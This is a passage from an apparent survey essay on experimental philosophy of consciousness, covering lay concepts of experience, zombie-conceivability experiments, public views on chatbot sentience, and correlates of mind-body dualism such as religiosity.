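Brian Talbot objected that participants in the original robot study had answered too quickly, and that only their considered judgments matter. Sytsma and Machery responded with new studies. In one, they first gave participants trick questions that encourage people to stop and think, and most of those who got at least one right still answered that Jimmy saw the colour. In another, they printed the story so badly that people had to read it slowly, and most participants again gave that answer. Haste therefore does not seem to explain the original result.

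Another way to avoid ambiguity is to tell participants exactly what the question means. For *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), Anthony Peressini told his participants that each of us has an inner life, so that there is something it is like to be us, while thermostats and bread machines have none. He called things with an inner life "experiencers". He concluded that people do have a concept of the felt qualities of experience, but think of them as physical.

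Wyrwa objects that Peressini's participants were applying a concept he had just taught them. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, also denies that Peressini's data undermine the robot result. Wyrwa's objection is fair, but the lesson was only a few sentences long, and a concept people can learn that quickly is probably close to something they already understood. If Peressini is right that people think of felt qualities as physical, they can have a general concept of experience and still see no hard problem. In that case, it would be a mistake to conclude that people lack problem intuitions because they lack the concept.

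### Could a robot see red but be unable to feel pain?

The robot argument has another weakness, even if everyone understands "see" in the experiential sense. It depends on the assumption that anyone who thinks the robot has one kind of experience should think it has the other kind too. But some people who are born unable to feel pain can still see red. Someone who has the concept of phenomenal consciousness might likewise think that a robot with a camera has some sort of visual experience but cannot feel pain in its metal arms. This person would give the same answers as Sytsma and Machery's non-philosophers.

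Wyrwa mainly objects that researchers have tested too few kinds of mental state. Philosophers also count thoughts and the sense of self as phenomenally conscious, but none of the sixteen papers Wyrwa reviewed covered either. Besides being experiences, seeing red and feeling pain both happen automatically, give information about the world or the body, and can matter for survival. So even if people had treated the two alike, experience might not have been the reason. Wyrwa therefore recommends asking about the full range of states that philosophers consider phenomenally conscious, along with some they do not.

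This objection works better against the claim that people *have* the concept than against the claim that they lack it. To show that a child had the concept of a mammal, we would need to see the child group whales and bats with dogs, but seeing the child put whales with fish might be enough to raise doubts. Wyrwa's complaint about wording is more damaging to the sceptics. Researchers chose "seeing red" because the phrase makes philosophers think of experience, but they did not check that it has the same effect on anyone else. Wyrwa concludes that we do not yet know whether people have the concept.

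There is some evidence that context affects whether people treat seeing colour as an experience. In research on how people divide up mental abilities, they tend to group seeing colours with thinking and remembering rather than with pain, but they group dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with feelings like pain. Reuter suggests that people treat colour as a matter of experience when they attend to what goes on inside a person, but not when they think about coloured objects. This is plausible, since someone who dreams of a red box has no red box to think about. If so, a story about moving boxes around a room is a poor way to test whether people have the concept.

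Chalmers thinks that concepts of particular experiences are enough for problem intuitions. If he is right, the general concept of experience matters less for the hard problem than for the obviousness claim. Wyrwa accepts that whether people have those particular concepts is a separate question. A robot study cannot answer it, because someone may have a concept of how pain feels and still deny that robots feel pain.

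### Pain in the ankle and red on the tomato

Sytsma and Machery initially proposed that people sort mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has them, rather than by whether there is something it is like to have them. On this account, people say that a robot can see red, which is neutral, but can't feel pain, which is unpleasant. Sytsma abandoned this account after further experiments.

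He later proposed that people think of colours as belonging to objects and of pains as belonging to parts of the body. On this view, people think the red is already on the box for Jimmy to see, but a metal arm has no pain in it for him to feel.

This fits the earlier finding that most people think a wounded soldier can have a pain without feeling it. People also accept the reverse case, in which someone seems to feel a pain but doesn't have one. Reuter, Dustin Phillips and Sytsma told participants about Jenny, who has taken an antidepressant and suddenly has what feels like a pain in her ankle, and 65% agreed that she might merely be hallucinating the pain. Most philosophers of pain would say this is impossible, because if it feels to Jenny as if she is in pain, she is in pain.

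Ordinary speech gives similar evidence. Reuter found that people tend to say they *feel* a mild pain but *have* a severe one. With colours and smells, they similarly talk about how things appear when they are less sure how things are. Other researchers think the word "pain" has more than one meaning, and some have found that people's answers change with the context.

The evidence about colour is more mixed. Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols asked participants to consider a human who says a tomato is red and an alien who says the same tomato is green. Only 47% said one was right and the other wrong, and the rest said there was no fact of the matter. Critics of this study ran their own and found that 72% of participants thought of colours as real features of objects.

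If Sytsma's proposal is right, people who say that a robot feels no pain may mean that nothing in its body could hurt, without making a judgment about consciousness in general. But participants' acceptance of unfelt pains is weak evidence that people lack a concept of experience. To say that the soldier has a pain but does not feel it, participants must distinguish the pain from the feeling of it, and this feeling is very close to what philosophers mean by an experience of pain. People may use the word "pain" for something in the leg and still be able to talk about what it feels like.

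### Is "what it's like" a technical phrase?

Asking people directly whether there is something it is like to be a robot may not avoid the problems raised by "see", "pain" and "experience", because philosophers may not use "what it's like" in its everyday sense either.

Liu (2023), in *X-Phi and the challenge from ad hoc concepts*, begins with an example. Meera and Luke are watching John swing skilfully along some monkey bars, and Meera says, "John is such a gibbon." Luke knows that John is not an ape, so he works out that she means someone who is good at swinging. He forms a new concept on the spot that covers both gibbons and people like John, which linguists call an ad hoc concept. If people keep using the word this way, the new meaning may become standard for some speakers while others still have to work it out.

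Liu argues that philosophers' concepts of what an experience is like began in the same way, except that philosophers narrowed the ordinary meaning instead of widening it. They use "what it is like" only for how an experience feels. In everyday English, the phrase need not be about experience. When Juan tells his children what it was like before there were computers, he may talk about typewriters and letters. Liu draws on the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's account, which says that John knows what it is like to live in the forest if he knows how living there affects him. That could include how it feels, but also other effects.

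If this is right, a short vignette may not give readers enough context to work out the philosophers' meaning. Liu therefore thinks researchers are wrong to infer from survey answers that people lack the concept or the intuitions that go with it.

This is a good reason not to infer that people *cannot* grasp the concept, but it is a problem for the view that problem intuitions are universal. If people have to learn the concept from context before they can have the intuition, those who have never come across such a context do not have the intuition yet. That is close to the training hypothesis, although the training might consist of a single conversation.

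Owesen (2021), in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that "what it's like" has a technical meaning in philosophers' discussions of consciousness, so ordinary people's use of the phrase does not show that they believe in phenomenal consciousness. Owesen concludes that we cannot yet say whether common sense supports realism about phenomenal consciousness or eliminativism, the view that there is no such thing.

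If participants in the Mary's room survey used the phrase in Stoljar's everyday sense, they meant only that Mary does not know how seeing red would affect her. But seeing a red tomato has few effects on most people apart from how it looks to them, so participants were probably thinking of how red looks, whether or not they would recognise the general category of phenomenal consciousness. In this case, at least, the everyday phrase seems to come close to the philosophers' meaning with little explanation.

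### What people say consciousness is

Researchers can also ask people to define consciousness in their own words. Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness*, collected definitions from 202 people, mostly in Western countries. The most common word was "awareness", which 62% used in some form. A third mentioned choosing or controlling actions, and 19% mentioned being awake or alert. Only 16%, or 33 people, mentioned subjective feeling or experience, the meaning closest to the philosophers' own. Twelve people referred to the brain, and nobody mentioned the hard problem.

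The 16% figure probably underestimates how many people have the idea. Graziano and Christian note that many who wrote "awareness" may have meant subjective experience but lacked the words for it. They also stress that the survey measured what comes to mind when people think about the word, not what they believe. If you asked people what a dog is, few would mention that it has lungs. Still, if experience were as obvious a part of consciousness as some philosophers think, we would expect more than one person in six to mention it.

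### Do people think chatbots have experiences?

Unlike Jimmy, a robot that could only move boxes, a chatbot can discuss pain and grief at length. In an early study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT could have subjective experience. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it did, and this belief was stronger among people who used ChatGPT more often.

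Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 838 members of the US public and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answers were as follows.

| By the year | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The median member of the public also gave a 25% chance that such systems would never exist, compared with 10% for the median researcher.

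The two surveys' results are compatible. Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds would include someone who thought there was only a 5% chance that ChatGPT has experiences, so the figure doesn't mean that most people believed chatbots were conscious. Both surveys asked about older systems, and people may answer differently about today's.

The link with use could run in either direction. People who find chatbots lifelike may choose to talk to them more, but talking to them could also change people's minds. Fiala, Arico and Nichols argue that cues such as a face or interactive behaviour automatically incline people to attribute mental states to something, although they may overrule this inclination when they stop to think. A chatbot may have no face, but it is far more interactive than Jimmy. The essay *Behaviourism's Revenge* suggests that a growing number of people already experience AI as conscious,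 rather than seeing AI consciousness as a theoretical possibility.

Like Peressini's study, a survey about "subjective experience" has to rely on a term that participants may not normally use in the philosophers' sense. Their answers show where people apply the idea once a researcher has raised it, but are much weaker evidence that people already had the idea.

### Why denying that a machine has experiences is different from seeing a hard problem

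People can be certain that no chatbot feels anything without finding experience hard to explain. Chalmers calls this certainty a distribution intuition. Most people would also deny that a chatbot can digest a sandwich, but they don't find digestion mysterious. They think digestion needs a stomach or something like one, and they may think feelings need a living brain.

McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, discuss what they call nomological behaviorism, the view that, by the laws of nature, any robot disposed to behave exactly as a conscious being does would be conscious too. A physicalist can reject this view because they think experience depends on the chemistry of neurons. Someone else might believe that a chatbot has experiences and have no idea how circuits or neurons could produce them. Chalmers takes the possibility of conscious machines seriously and also thinks that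 consciousness poses a hard problem.

For this reason, Díaz counted none of the robot studies as a direct test of the central intuitions. He found only one such test before his own surveys, Gottlieb and Lombrozo's work on what science could explain.

People's reasons would be more informative than their verdicts. If someone says a robot cannot feel pain because it's "only circuits", a researcher could ask whether a brain that is "only neurons" can feel pain. Someone who answers that neurons are different probably has a view about which materials can produce experience, while someone who finds the brain just as puzzling as the robot is much closer to seeing a hard problem.

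## Why do philosophical zombies seem conceivable?

A philosophical zombie is made of exactly the same materials as a conscious person but has no experience. Its materials therefore can't explain why it lacks experience, as people might think a robot's do. People who find zombies conceivable seem to be treating experience as something extra, which is why philosophers use zombies to argue against physicalism.

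In *Zombie Intuitions* (2021), Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma propose that philosophical zombies owe much of their intuitive appeal to their name. People know zombies from horror films as monsters with no inner life, and may carry this association into the thought experiment. Their experiments show that the name strengthens the intuition, but at least half of the intuition remains without it.

### The zombie argument

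Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, sets out the argument, which Chalmers made famous, roughly as follows:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The third step follows from what physicalism means. If everything about the mind is physical, then copying all the physical facts about a person copies the mind too, and a copy without experience is impossible. "Possible" here covers more than what the laws of nature allow. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers (2022) says he would of course expect a real duplicate of himself to be conscious, and thinks only that the idea of an unconscious one contains no contradiction.

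Some physicalists reject the second step, from conceivability to possibility, and say that we can conceive of things that are not possible. The first step, that zombies are conceivable, is the one that rests on an intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people, if any, think zombies exist, but many think they are at least conceivable.

First impressions of conceivability can be wrong. Someone may find it conceivable that 2,491 is a prime number before learning that it is 47 times 53. The zombie argument therefore requires that zombies still be conceivable after ideal reasoning. Chalmers also distinguishes negative from positive conceivability. A claim is negatively conceivable if reasoning alone cannot rule it out, and positively conceivable if someone can imagine a coherent situation in which it would be true. Cortesi states the argument's first step in terms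 of negative conceivability. Fischer and Sytsma tested the positive kind, because Chalmers considers it the better guide to what is possible.

### How a familiar word could mislead

Fischer and Sytsma's explanation starts with how people understand ordinary speech. The word "tomato" brings red to mind within about a quarter of a second, and listeners assume the tomato is red unless the speaker says it is green. When context contradicts an assumption like this, listeners can usually drop it within a second.

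Associations that don't fit the context are harder to suppress when a word has several related senses and one is much more common than the rest. The word brings to mind the features of its usual sense even when the speaker means a rare one. If the rare sense shares only some of those features, listeners have to suppress the others while keeping the shared ones, and features that usually occur together tend to reactivate each other. Listeners may then go on drawing conclusions that the context has ruled out. Fischer and Sytsma call this linguistic salience bias.

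The word "zombie" meets the conditions. *Supplementary Materials for Zombie Intuitions* reports that two coders classified its uses in a random sample of sentences from a large collection of American English. About 81% of the uses they could classify had the film sense, and 0.3% had the philosophical one. To understand the philosophical sense, a reader has to set aside the rotting flesh and attacks on humans but keep the idea that zombies lack experience.

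The thought experiment therefore gives readers conflicting cues. A normal brain and normal behaviour suggest that the creature is conscious, while the word "zombie" suggests that it is not. If the bias leads them to give more weight to the word, readers will find it easier to accept a normal body without experience. They won't notice the films' influence, so they may take the result for an insight about consciousness.

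A preliminary survey of 213 people supports the claim that the word "zombie" suggests a lack of experience. Participants rated how plausible it was that various beings were conscious. They gave zombies lower ratings than "beings that have rotting bodies and attack and eat humans", a description that fits film zombies. On two of the four wordings of the question, they also rated zombies significantly lower than geraniums.

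### Zombies and duplicates

For the main experiment, Fischer and Sytsma advertised a free personality test on Google and asked people to answer some questions before taking it. Of the 638 eligible participants, all with little or no training in philosophy, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension. The difference between the two words also appeared among those who failed the checks.

Participants read a story in which scientists scan a person and build an exact physical copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". The story called the copy a "zombie" for half the participants and a "duplicate" for the other half. Participants then rated statements about the copy from 1 ("totally disagree") to 7 ("totally agree"). On the first three statements about consciousness in the table below, the average rating was 5.02 for the duplicate and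 4.20 for the zombie, which is close to neutral.

Participants counted as conceiving of a philosophical zombie only if they accepted that the creature had a normal brain and behaved normally, but denied that it was conscious. Among the 188 people who accepted that its brain and behavior were normal, the following shares disagreed with each statement about consciousness.

| Statement (shortened) | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
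|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32% | 20% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings | 40% | 20% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31% | 16% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31% | 22% |

The difference on the last statement could be due to chance. The difference on the first statement is significant only on a one-tailed test in the predicted direction.

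Fischer and Sytsma conclude that linguistic salience bias accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, since the name "zombie" roughly doubled the share of people who denied consciousness on two of the statements. They also conclude that most people without philosophical training cannot positively conceive of zombies, because only 15–20% did so when the story used the neutral word.

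They also argue that this minority's views should carry little weight. Neither education nor scientific training predicted people's answers, though more religious participants were slightly less likely to say that the creature was conscious (a correlation of −0.23). The minority therefore seemed no better qualified to judge than the majority, and disagreement from most equally qualified people is a reason to doubt a judgment. But this reasoning works only if both groups understood the story in the same way.

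### Did the word mislead people or help them?

In the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"*, several philosophers doubted the paper's conclusions. Chalmers agrees that the word "zombie" is slanted, but says it is meant to be, like "non-conscious duplicate". In his view, the experiment in effect asked one group whether a zombie would be conscious and the other whether a duplicate would be. He would answer "no, by definition" to the first question and "yes" to the second, and neither answer shows whether an unconscious duplicate is conceivable.

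The phrase "all is dark inside" makes this problem worse. Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, points out that the story never mentions experience before using the metaphor, and that "dark" can also mean sinister or pessimistic. In the preliminary survey, people found it fairly plausible that beings who are dark inside have conscious experiences. Fischer and Sytsma themselves suggest that these people took the phrase to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". Anyone who read the main story that way was imagining a miserable person, and would say that the duplicate was conscious. The word "zombie" may simply have helped more people understand what "dark" meant.

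The best evidence that films had some influence comes from statements unrelated to the metaphor. People who read about a "zombie" agreed slightly more that the creature would have a rotting body and eat humans, although the story had ruled this out. But the word made no significant difference to whether people expected the creature to move slowly and have a lifeless face. The experiment cannot distinguish people who were misled by the word from those it helped to understand the story, so "up to half" is best read as an upper limit.

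Fischer and Sytsma had good reason to use a metaphor, because participants who were told outright that the duplicate had no experience could have repeated this back without considering whether it fitted with a normal brain. They also cite Peressini, who asked literally. Only 8% of his students thought a medical procedure could remove someone's inner experience without changing their brain or behaviour, and only 12% thought there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them with no inner experience. Liu replies that the students may have been thinking about what the laws of nature allow, in which case Chalmers would also say no.

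The result was very different in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, where 68 of 94 online participants gave a rating that counted as finding a nonconscious humanoid conceivable. This is weaker evidence that people can conceive of philosophical zombies than it seems, because a humanoid that functions like a person need not have a human brain. A physicalist who thinks experience depends on living neurons could easily find a nonconscious humanoid conceivable.

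Fischer and Sytsma described to 58 people a physical duplicate that "lacks conscious experiences" and asked them directly about it. On average, participants leaned slightly towards saying that such duplicates might conceivably exist one day, but about a third were neutral, and 17% said the story was both contradictory and conceivable. Fischer and Sytsma concluded that people without training cannot reliably answer questions about conceivability. They may be right, but participants may also have read "might exist one day" as a question about future technology.

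### What comes with a duplicate?

The word "duplicate" may not be neutral either. In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish (2022) distinguishes two kinds of duplicate. A bare duplicate has a person's physical properties and no others, while a rich duplicate also has whatever normally accompanies those properties. The zombie argument is about bare duplicates, and Frankish compares imagining one to imagining a duplicate fire that does not burn.

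The story was set in the future of our own world, so participants had little reason to imagine a duplicate without consciousness. They would expect a working brain to come with everything that normally comes with one. Someone who thinks that experience is a non-physical thing which the brain produces, much as a fire produces smoke, is not a physicalist but would still expect the duplicate to be conscious. We therefore cannot treat everyone who expected this as rejecting the zombie intuition.

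People also have doubts about duplicates when nobody mentions zombies or darkness. Reuter describes a study by Sytsma and Snater in which average ratings of whether an exact physical duplicate would feel pain or have dreams were close to the midpoint.

Liu suggests replacing the metaphor with a statement that, as far as the duplicate's mind is concerned, the lights are on but nobody is home. An experiment could also use Frankish's distinction by telling participants that the laws of nature might be different. Nobody seems to have tried either change yet.

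### The intuition without the word

Philosophers were making the same argument before they settled on the word "zombie". Chalmers mentions Ned Block's "absent qualia" and Keith Campbell's "imitation man", and says these labels did not seem noticeably less effective. This is only his impression, but it concerns philosophers, whose intuitions most need explaining, and the zombie experiment excluded anyone with more than minimal training in philosophy. The word "zombie" could still have some effect on philosophers, because Fischer and his colleagues have found that other words produce linguistic salience bias in professional philosophers.

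Other problem intuitions do not involve the word "zombie". Most people share the intuition about Mary, for example, and her story does not resemble a horror film. Colour inversion is an even closer comparison, because it also involves two people who are physically alike but differ in their experience. Fischer and Sytsma accept that no single mechanism explains every problem intuition, and they expect researchers to find separate explanations for the others. Berent explains both zombies and colour inversion by intuitive dualism, though she concedes that the zombie case alone cannot show whether the separation between mind and body lies in human psychology or in consciousness itself.

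Fischer and Sytsma also think that arguments like this one create the impression of a hard problem, so that refuting them would help dissolve it. But that impression may instead be what makes zombies seem conceivable. Someone who cannot see why firing neurons should hurt will find it easy to imagine them firing without any pain. In that case, the zombie example vividly illustrates the explanatory gap, and the puzzle would survive even if philosophers stopped using it.

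In recent debate, some physicalists have answered the zombie argument with "shombies", exact physical copies of us that are conscious with nothing non-physical added. Shombies seem conceivable too. But if the physical facts are enough for experience in a shombie, an identical copy cannot lack it, so zombies and shombies cannot both be possible. Either one of them only seems conceivable, or conceivability is a poor guide to possibility.

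Cortesi argues that this apparent draw favours the dualist. He defends phenomenal essentialism, the view that anyone who thinks of an experience in terms of how it feels can grasp what it essentially is. Water is different, because people can know it as the clear liquid in rivers without knowing that it is H2O. If feeling pain reveals what pain is, and the feeling does not seem to involve neurons, then neurons without pain will seem conceivable whatever we call the creature that has them. Frankish objects that reflecting on our concepts cannot settle whether introspection reveals the nature of experience, because that is an empirical question.

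Cortesi finds phenomenal essentialism intuitively very plausible, but many people without philosophical training may not. It fits naturally with the idea that whatever feels like pain is pain, which most participants in the study about Jenny's ankle did not accept. If most people think of pain as those participants did, phenomenal essentialism may make zombies seem conceivable mainly to people who have learned to think of pain as philosophers do.

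## Which people find consciousness mysterious?

About two in five participants in Díaz's last survey leaned towards a problem intuition about pain. How they differ from the rest could help us work out where the intuitions come from. If Irvine is right that the intuitions depend on shallow factors such as thinking style, people who have them should think differently from people who don't. If people absorb the intuitions from their culture, religious people may be more likely to have them.

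Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people differ in their views of the mind, but they have mostly asked whether people believe the mind is separate from the body, rather than whether people find experience hard to explain. Religious people and people who trust their intuitions are more likely to believe the mind is separate, but there is little evidence that they are also more puzzled by experience.

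### From one scale to eight

In 1989 the psychologist Keith Stanovich published the Dualism Scale, a questionnaire of 27 statements that gives each person a single score. Forstmann and Burgmer (2026), in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, object that this score combines quite different ideas. One of the statements is "Minds are inside brains but are not the same as brains." A dualist could agree with this, but so could a physicalist who thinks of the mind as something the brain does. Barušs and Moore (1998), in *Beliefs About Consciousness and Reality of Participants at ‘Tucson II’*, also placed beliefs on a single dimension, from material to transcendent, when they surveyed people at a scientific meeting on consciousness.

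A single score for dualism versus physicalism makes sense only if people reject one as strongly as they accept the other. Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013), in *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, asked 850 Finnish volunteers to rate 25 statements from 1 to 5. The statements fell into three groups: dualism (mind and body are distinct), monism (they are fundamentally the same) and emergentism (the mind is different from the brain but depends on it). If dualism and monism were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation between them would be close to −1. It was −0.14, so people's dualism scores barely predicted their monism scores. Emergentism was the most popular view, with an average rating of 3.34, followed by monism (3.09) and dualism (2.61).

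The Nature of Mind Scale divides beliefs more finely, with three statements for each of eight philosophical positions. People rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Forstmann and Burgmer gave the scale to 1,074 people in four studies. The averages were as follows.

| Position | Example of a statement (shortened) | Average, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Mind and body interact through a two-way causal relationship | 5.00 |
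| Non-reductive physicalism | Mental states depend on physical states but cannot be reduced to them | 4.33 |
| Mystical monism | Everything is interconnected and part of one ultimate reality | 4.31 |
| Neutral monism | A neutral substance underlies both physical and mental phenomena | 3.94 |
| Substance dualism | The mind can survive the death of the body | 3.67 |
| Reductive physicalism | The mind is identical to the brain | 3.45 |
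| Panpsychism | All physical things have some degree of consciousness | 3.28 |
| Idealism | The physical world is a mental construct | 2.56 |

Forstmann and Burgmer originally included statements that consciousness is an illusion, but people answered these much like the statements that the mind is the brain. The final scale doesn't include the illusion statements.

### Agreeing with incompatible positions

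Interactionism is the view that a non-physical mind and a physical body affect each other. Philosophers class it as a form of substance dualism, so anyone who accepts it should accept substance dualism too. Yet the average rating for interactionism was a point above the midpoint of 4, while the average for substance dualism was below it.

The wording probably explains this. Anyone who thinks mind and body affect each other can agree with the interactionist statements. Most people have had a stomach ache before an exam or felt more cheerful after a glass of wine, and a physicalist can accept both as cases of one physical process affecting another. The highest average in the table is therefore poor evidence that people are dualists.

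The second-highest average, for non-reductive physicalism, is also hard to interpret. All three statements for this position say that mental states cannot be "reduced" to physical states, and many participants may not have known what philosophers mean by this. In the first study, of 206 British students, people who agreed more with these statements also agreed slightly more with reductive physicalism (a correlation of 0.20), although the two positions contradict each other. In the second study, of 283 British adults, the correlation was −0.11.

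The students who agreed more with idealism, which says that everything is mental, also agreed more with reductive physicalism (0.34). Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that this is because both positions say there is only one kind of thing. A more mundane explanation is that some students tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Every statement in the scale begins with "I believe that" and none is scored in reverse, so these students would get higher scores on all eight positions.

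Some people may also hold contradictory views. Someone might think of the mind as the brain when a relative has a stroke, and as something that leaves the body when the relative dies. If this person has to choose between "dualist" and "physicalist", the choice will depend on the wording and on what they are thinking about at the time.

This makes it risky to compare the number of dualists in different surveys. *Beliefs Concerning the Nature of Consciousness* (Reggia, Huang and Katz, 2015) found that university students were split fairly evenly between dualists and materialists, with a significant number of idealists. *Dualism Persists in the Science of Mind* (Demertzi, Liew and colleagues, 2009) found that 67% of 250 students in Edinburgh agreed that "the mind and brain are two separate things", compared with 42% of 1,858 people surveyed from Liège, Belgium, at public and scientific meetings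 on consciousness. Everyone in both groups had to be counted as agreeing or disagreeing, and Demertzi and colleagues acknowledge that some people might have wanted to qualify their answers.

### Religion, intuition and personality

The table below lists the characteristics associated with substance dualism in the Nature of Mind studies. Paired numbers come from the first and second studies, and the rest come from the third, which had 246 participants from Britain and Ireland.

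| Characteristic | Correlation with substance dualism |
|---|---|
| Belief that the soul joins a world spirit or infinite force after death | 0.61 |
| Belief in an afterlife with God | 0.49 |
| Taking statements such as "Earth wants water" literally | 0.42 |
| Private religiosity, such as prayer | 0.38, 0.41 |
| Taking part in organised religion | 0.31, 0.27 |
| Trust in one's intuitions | 0.29 |
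| Belief in free will | 0.24 |
| Openness to experience | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 |

The correlations with afterlife beliefs are the largest, partly because the questions overlap. One of the three statements used to measure substance dualism is that the mind can survive the death of the body, and someone who believes in heaven can hardly disagree with that. The correlations with religiosity are more informative, since a person can pray without having a view on whether the mind is physical. These correlations are moderate. Even where the correlation is 0.41, religiosity accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in dualism scores.

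People who trusted their intuitions also agreed more with panpsychism, idealism and mystical monism. But people who enjoyed complex thought were no more physicalist than others, although *A free will needs a free mind* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2018) had found that people with a more analytical style were. The link with intuition has therefore held up better than the link with analysis. Both measures rely on self-report. Díaz instead measured reflection with trick questions, and found that it did not significantly predict problem intuitions.

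In the student sample, those who said they were good at understanding what others feel agreed less with reductive physicalism (−0.20). Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that this ability is linked to rejecting reductive views of the mind rather than to believing in a separate mind. They see some support for this in a study in which autistic people thought about the mind in less dualist and more physicalist ways. But the same students agreed less with idealism too (−0.27). Reductive physicalism and idealism were the two least popular positions in that sample, so these students may have been less willing to accept unpopular claims.

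Personality matters less. A correlation of 0.16 with openness accounts for under 3% of the variation in dualism, and the largest personality correlation that Forstmann and Burgmer mention, between openness and mystical monism, is only 0.24. The third study calculated 120 correlations, between eight positions and fifteen other measures. Even if none of the measures were related to beliefs about the mind, we would expect about six of these correlations to pass the usual significance test by chance. The correlations with afterlife beliefs are far too large to be due to chance, but the one with conscientiousness could easily be a chance result.

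Researchers have paid less attention to education. The fourth study recorded the education, age and nationality of its 339 participants, but only to describe the sample. In Edinburgh, humanities students were more likely than science students to deny that the mind is physical, but they may have held that view before choosing their subjects.

In the Liège survey, Demertzi and colleagues also found that men's odds of agreeing that the mind is fundamentally physical were about twice women's, and that differences in religious belief did not explain this. Most of Díaz's participants were men, so his surveys may somewhat overestimate how readily people in general accept that pain is brain activity.

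### Does religion make people dualists?

Religion may encourage dualism, dualism may make religion easier to believe, or a third factor, such as trust in intuition, may make people more inclined towards both. All three explanations predict the same correlation.

Riekki and colleagues favour an explanation of the third kind. They asked participants whether statements such as "Stars live in the sky" were literally true. They call a tendency to say yes "ontological confusion", because it involves attributing properties of living things to lifeless ones. Confusion correlated with dualism (0.54) and with religiosity (0.39). In a mediation analysis, dualism statistically accounted for part of the link between confusion and religiosity. We would expect this if confusion makes people dualists and dualism then makes religion easier to accept. They suggest that dualism may come from a bias that some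 people have more than others, rather than directly from mental processes that everyone shares.

If Riekki and colleagues are right, the innate hypothesis needs some revision, at least for dualism. But their correlations also fit other causal orders. In their model, about 0.23 of the 0.39 link between confusion and religiosity runs through dualism. If confusion instead makes people religious, and religion then makes them dualists, the same correlations imply that about 0.14 of the 0.54 link between confusion and dualism runs through religion. The technique would have produced an indirect effect either way, so it cannot establish which belief came first. Riekki and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to establish the causes.

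The samples are another reason for caution. At least 84% of the participants in each of the Nature of Mind studies were British. Riekki's volunteers came from Finnish mailing lists and internet message boards, and 38% had no religious affiliation. The people in the Liège survey were mostly Europeans, and were interested enough in consciousness to attend a meeting about it. Some surveys sampled people outside Europe, such as *Determinants of dualism in health science students* (2024), which surveyed 287 students in Argentina. The country sampled matters because beliefs about souls vary a good deal even between wealthy Western countries. Riekki and colleagues cite World Values Survey figures in which 73% of Americans thought an afterlife was possible, compared with 43% of Europeans.

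### Are the same people puzzled by experience?

Even within these surveys, religion predicts some beliefs about the mind much better than others. In the Liège survey, religious people had 7.9 times the odds of non-religious people of agreeing that some spiritual part of us survives death, but only 1.8 times the odds of agreeing that mind and brain are two separate things. For example, if 20% of non-religious people agreed with each statement, 66% of religious people would agree that something survives death, but only 31% that mind and brain are separate.

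The Finnish results are similar. Dualism correlated 0.51 with religiosity, but emergentism, the view that the mind depends on the brain but is more than brain activity, correlated only 0.18 with religiosity and 0.06 with ontological confusion. Emergentists have something close to a metaphysical problem intuition without believing in a soul, and neither religiosity nor ontological confusion predicts well who they are.

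Emergentism is still a view about what the mind is, and someone can hold it without finding experience hard to explain. The Nature of Mind Scale does not measure this puzzlement either. Forstmann and Burgmer quote one of its statements in two versions. One is that physical processes in the brain can fully explain consciousness, which would test for an explanatory intuition. The other is only that the mind is nothing but the brain and its functions. In both versions, the statement is just one of three in the score for reductive physicalism.

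A few studies come closer to the hard problem, and their results conflict. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness*, people who believed in an immortal soul tended to give less physicalist answers. But in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, Sytsma and Snater asked 404 people from around the world whether an exact physical duplicate of them would be conscious, and religiosity barely correlated with the answers (−0.06), although the participants were told that scientists could not copy a non-physical soul. Fischer and Sytsma had found a correlation of −0.23 in their zombie experiment. Education (0.09) and scores on two tests of reflection (0.01 and 0.08) also predicted very little.

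Openness predicted people's answers somewhat better. More open people were more likely to say that the duplicate would be conscious (0.18), which is surprising if they also tend to be dualists. But they were also more likely to say that it would solve problems (0.24), so they may just have thought that duplicates could do more.

Research on qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, provides the clearest contrast with belief in souls. In the Finnish survey, belief in paranormal phenomena such as telepathy was the best predictor of dualism, with a correlation of 0.70. But *Free will and paranormal beliefs* reports an earlier study in which paranormal beliefs did not correlate significantly with views on qualia. If that result is right, the people who take qualia seriously are not simply those who believe in spirits. However, taking qualia seriously is not quite the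 same as finding them hard to explain.

Age may also affect the two differently. In the Liège survey, people over 30 were less likely than younger people to say that mind and brain are separate. *Cognitive factors correlating with the metacognition of the phenomenal properties of experience* (Mogi, 2013) found that awareness of qualia increased with age and varied more from person to person than belief in free will did. Mogi takes the increase as a sign that people go on learning to notice the qualities of their experience. Older people may differ from younger ones for other reasons, such as what they were taught at school. But if people do learn to notice qualia, philosophy courses may be one place they learn it.

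## Does studying philosophy produce the intuitions?

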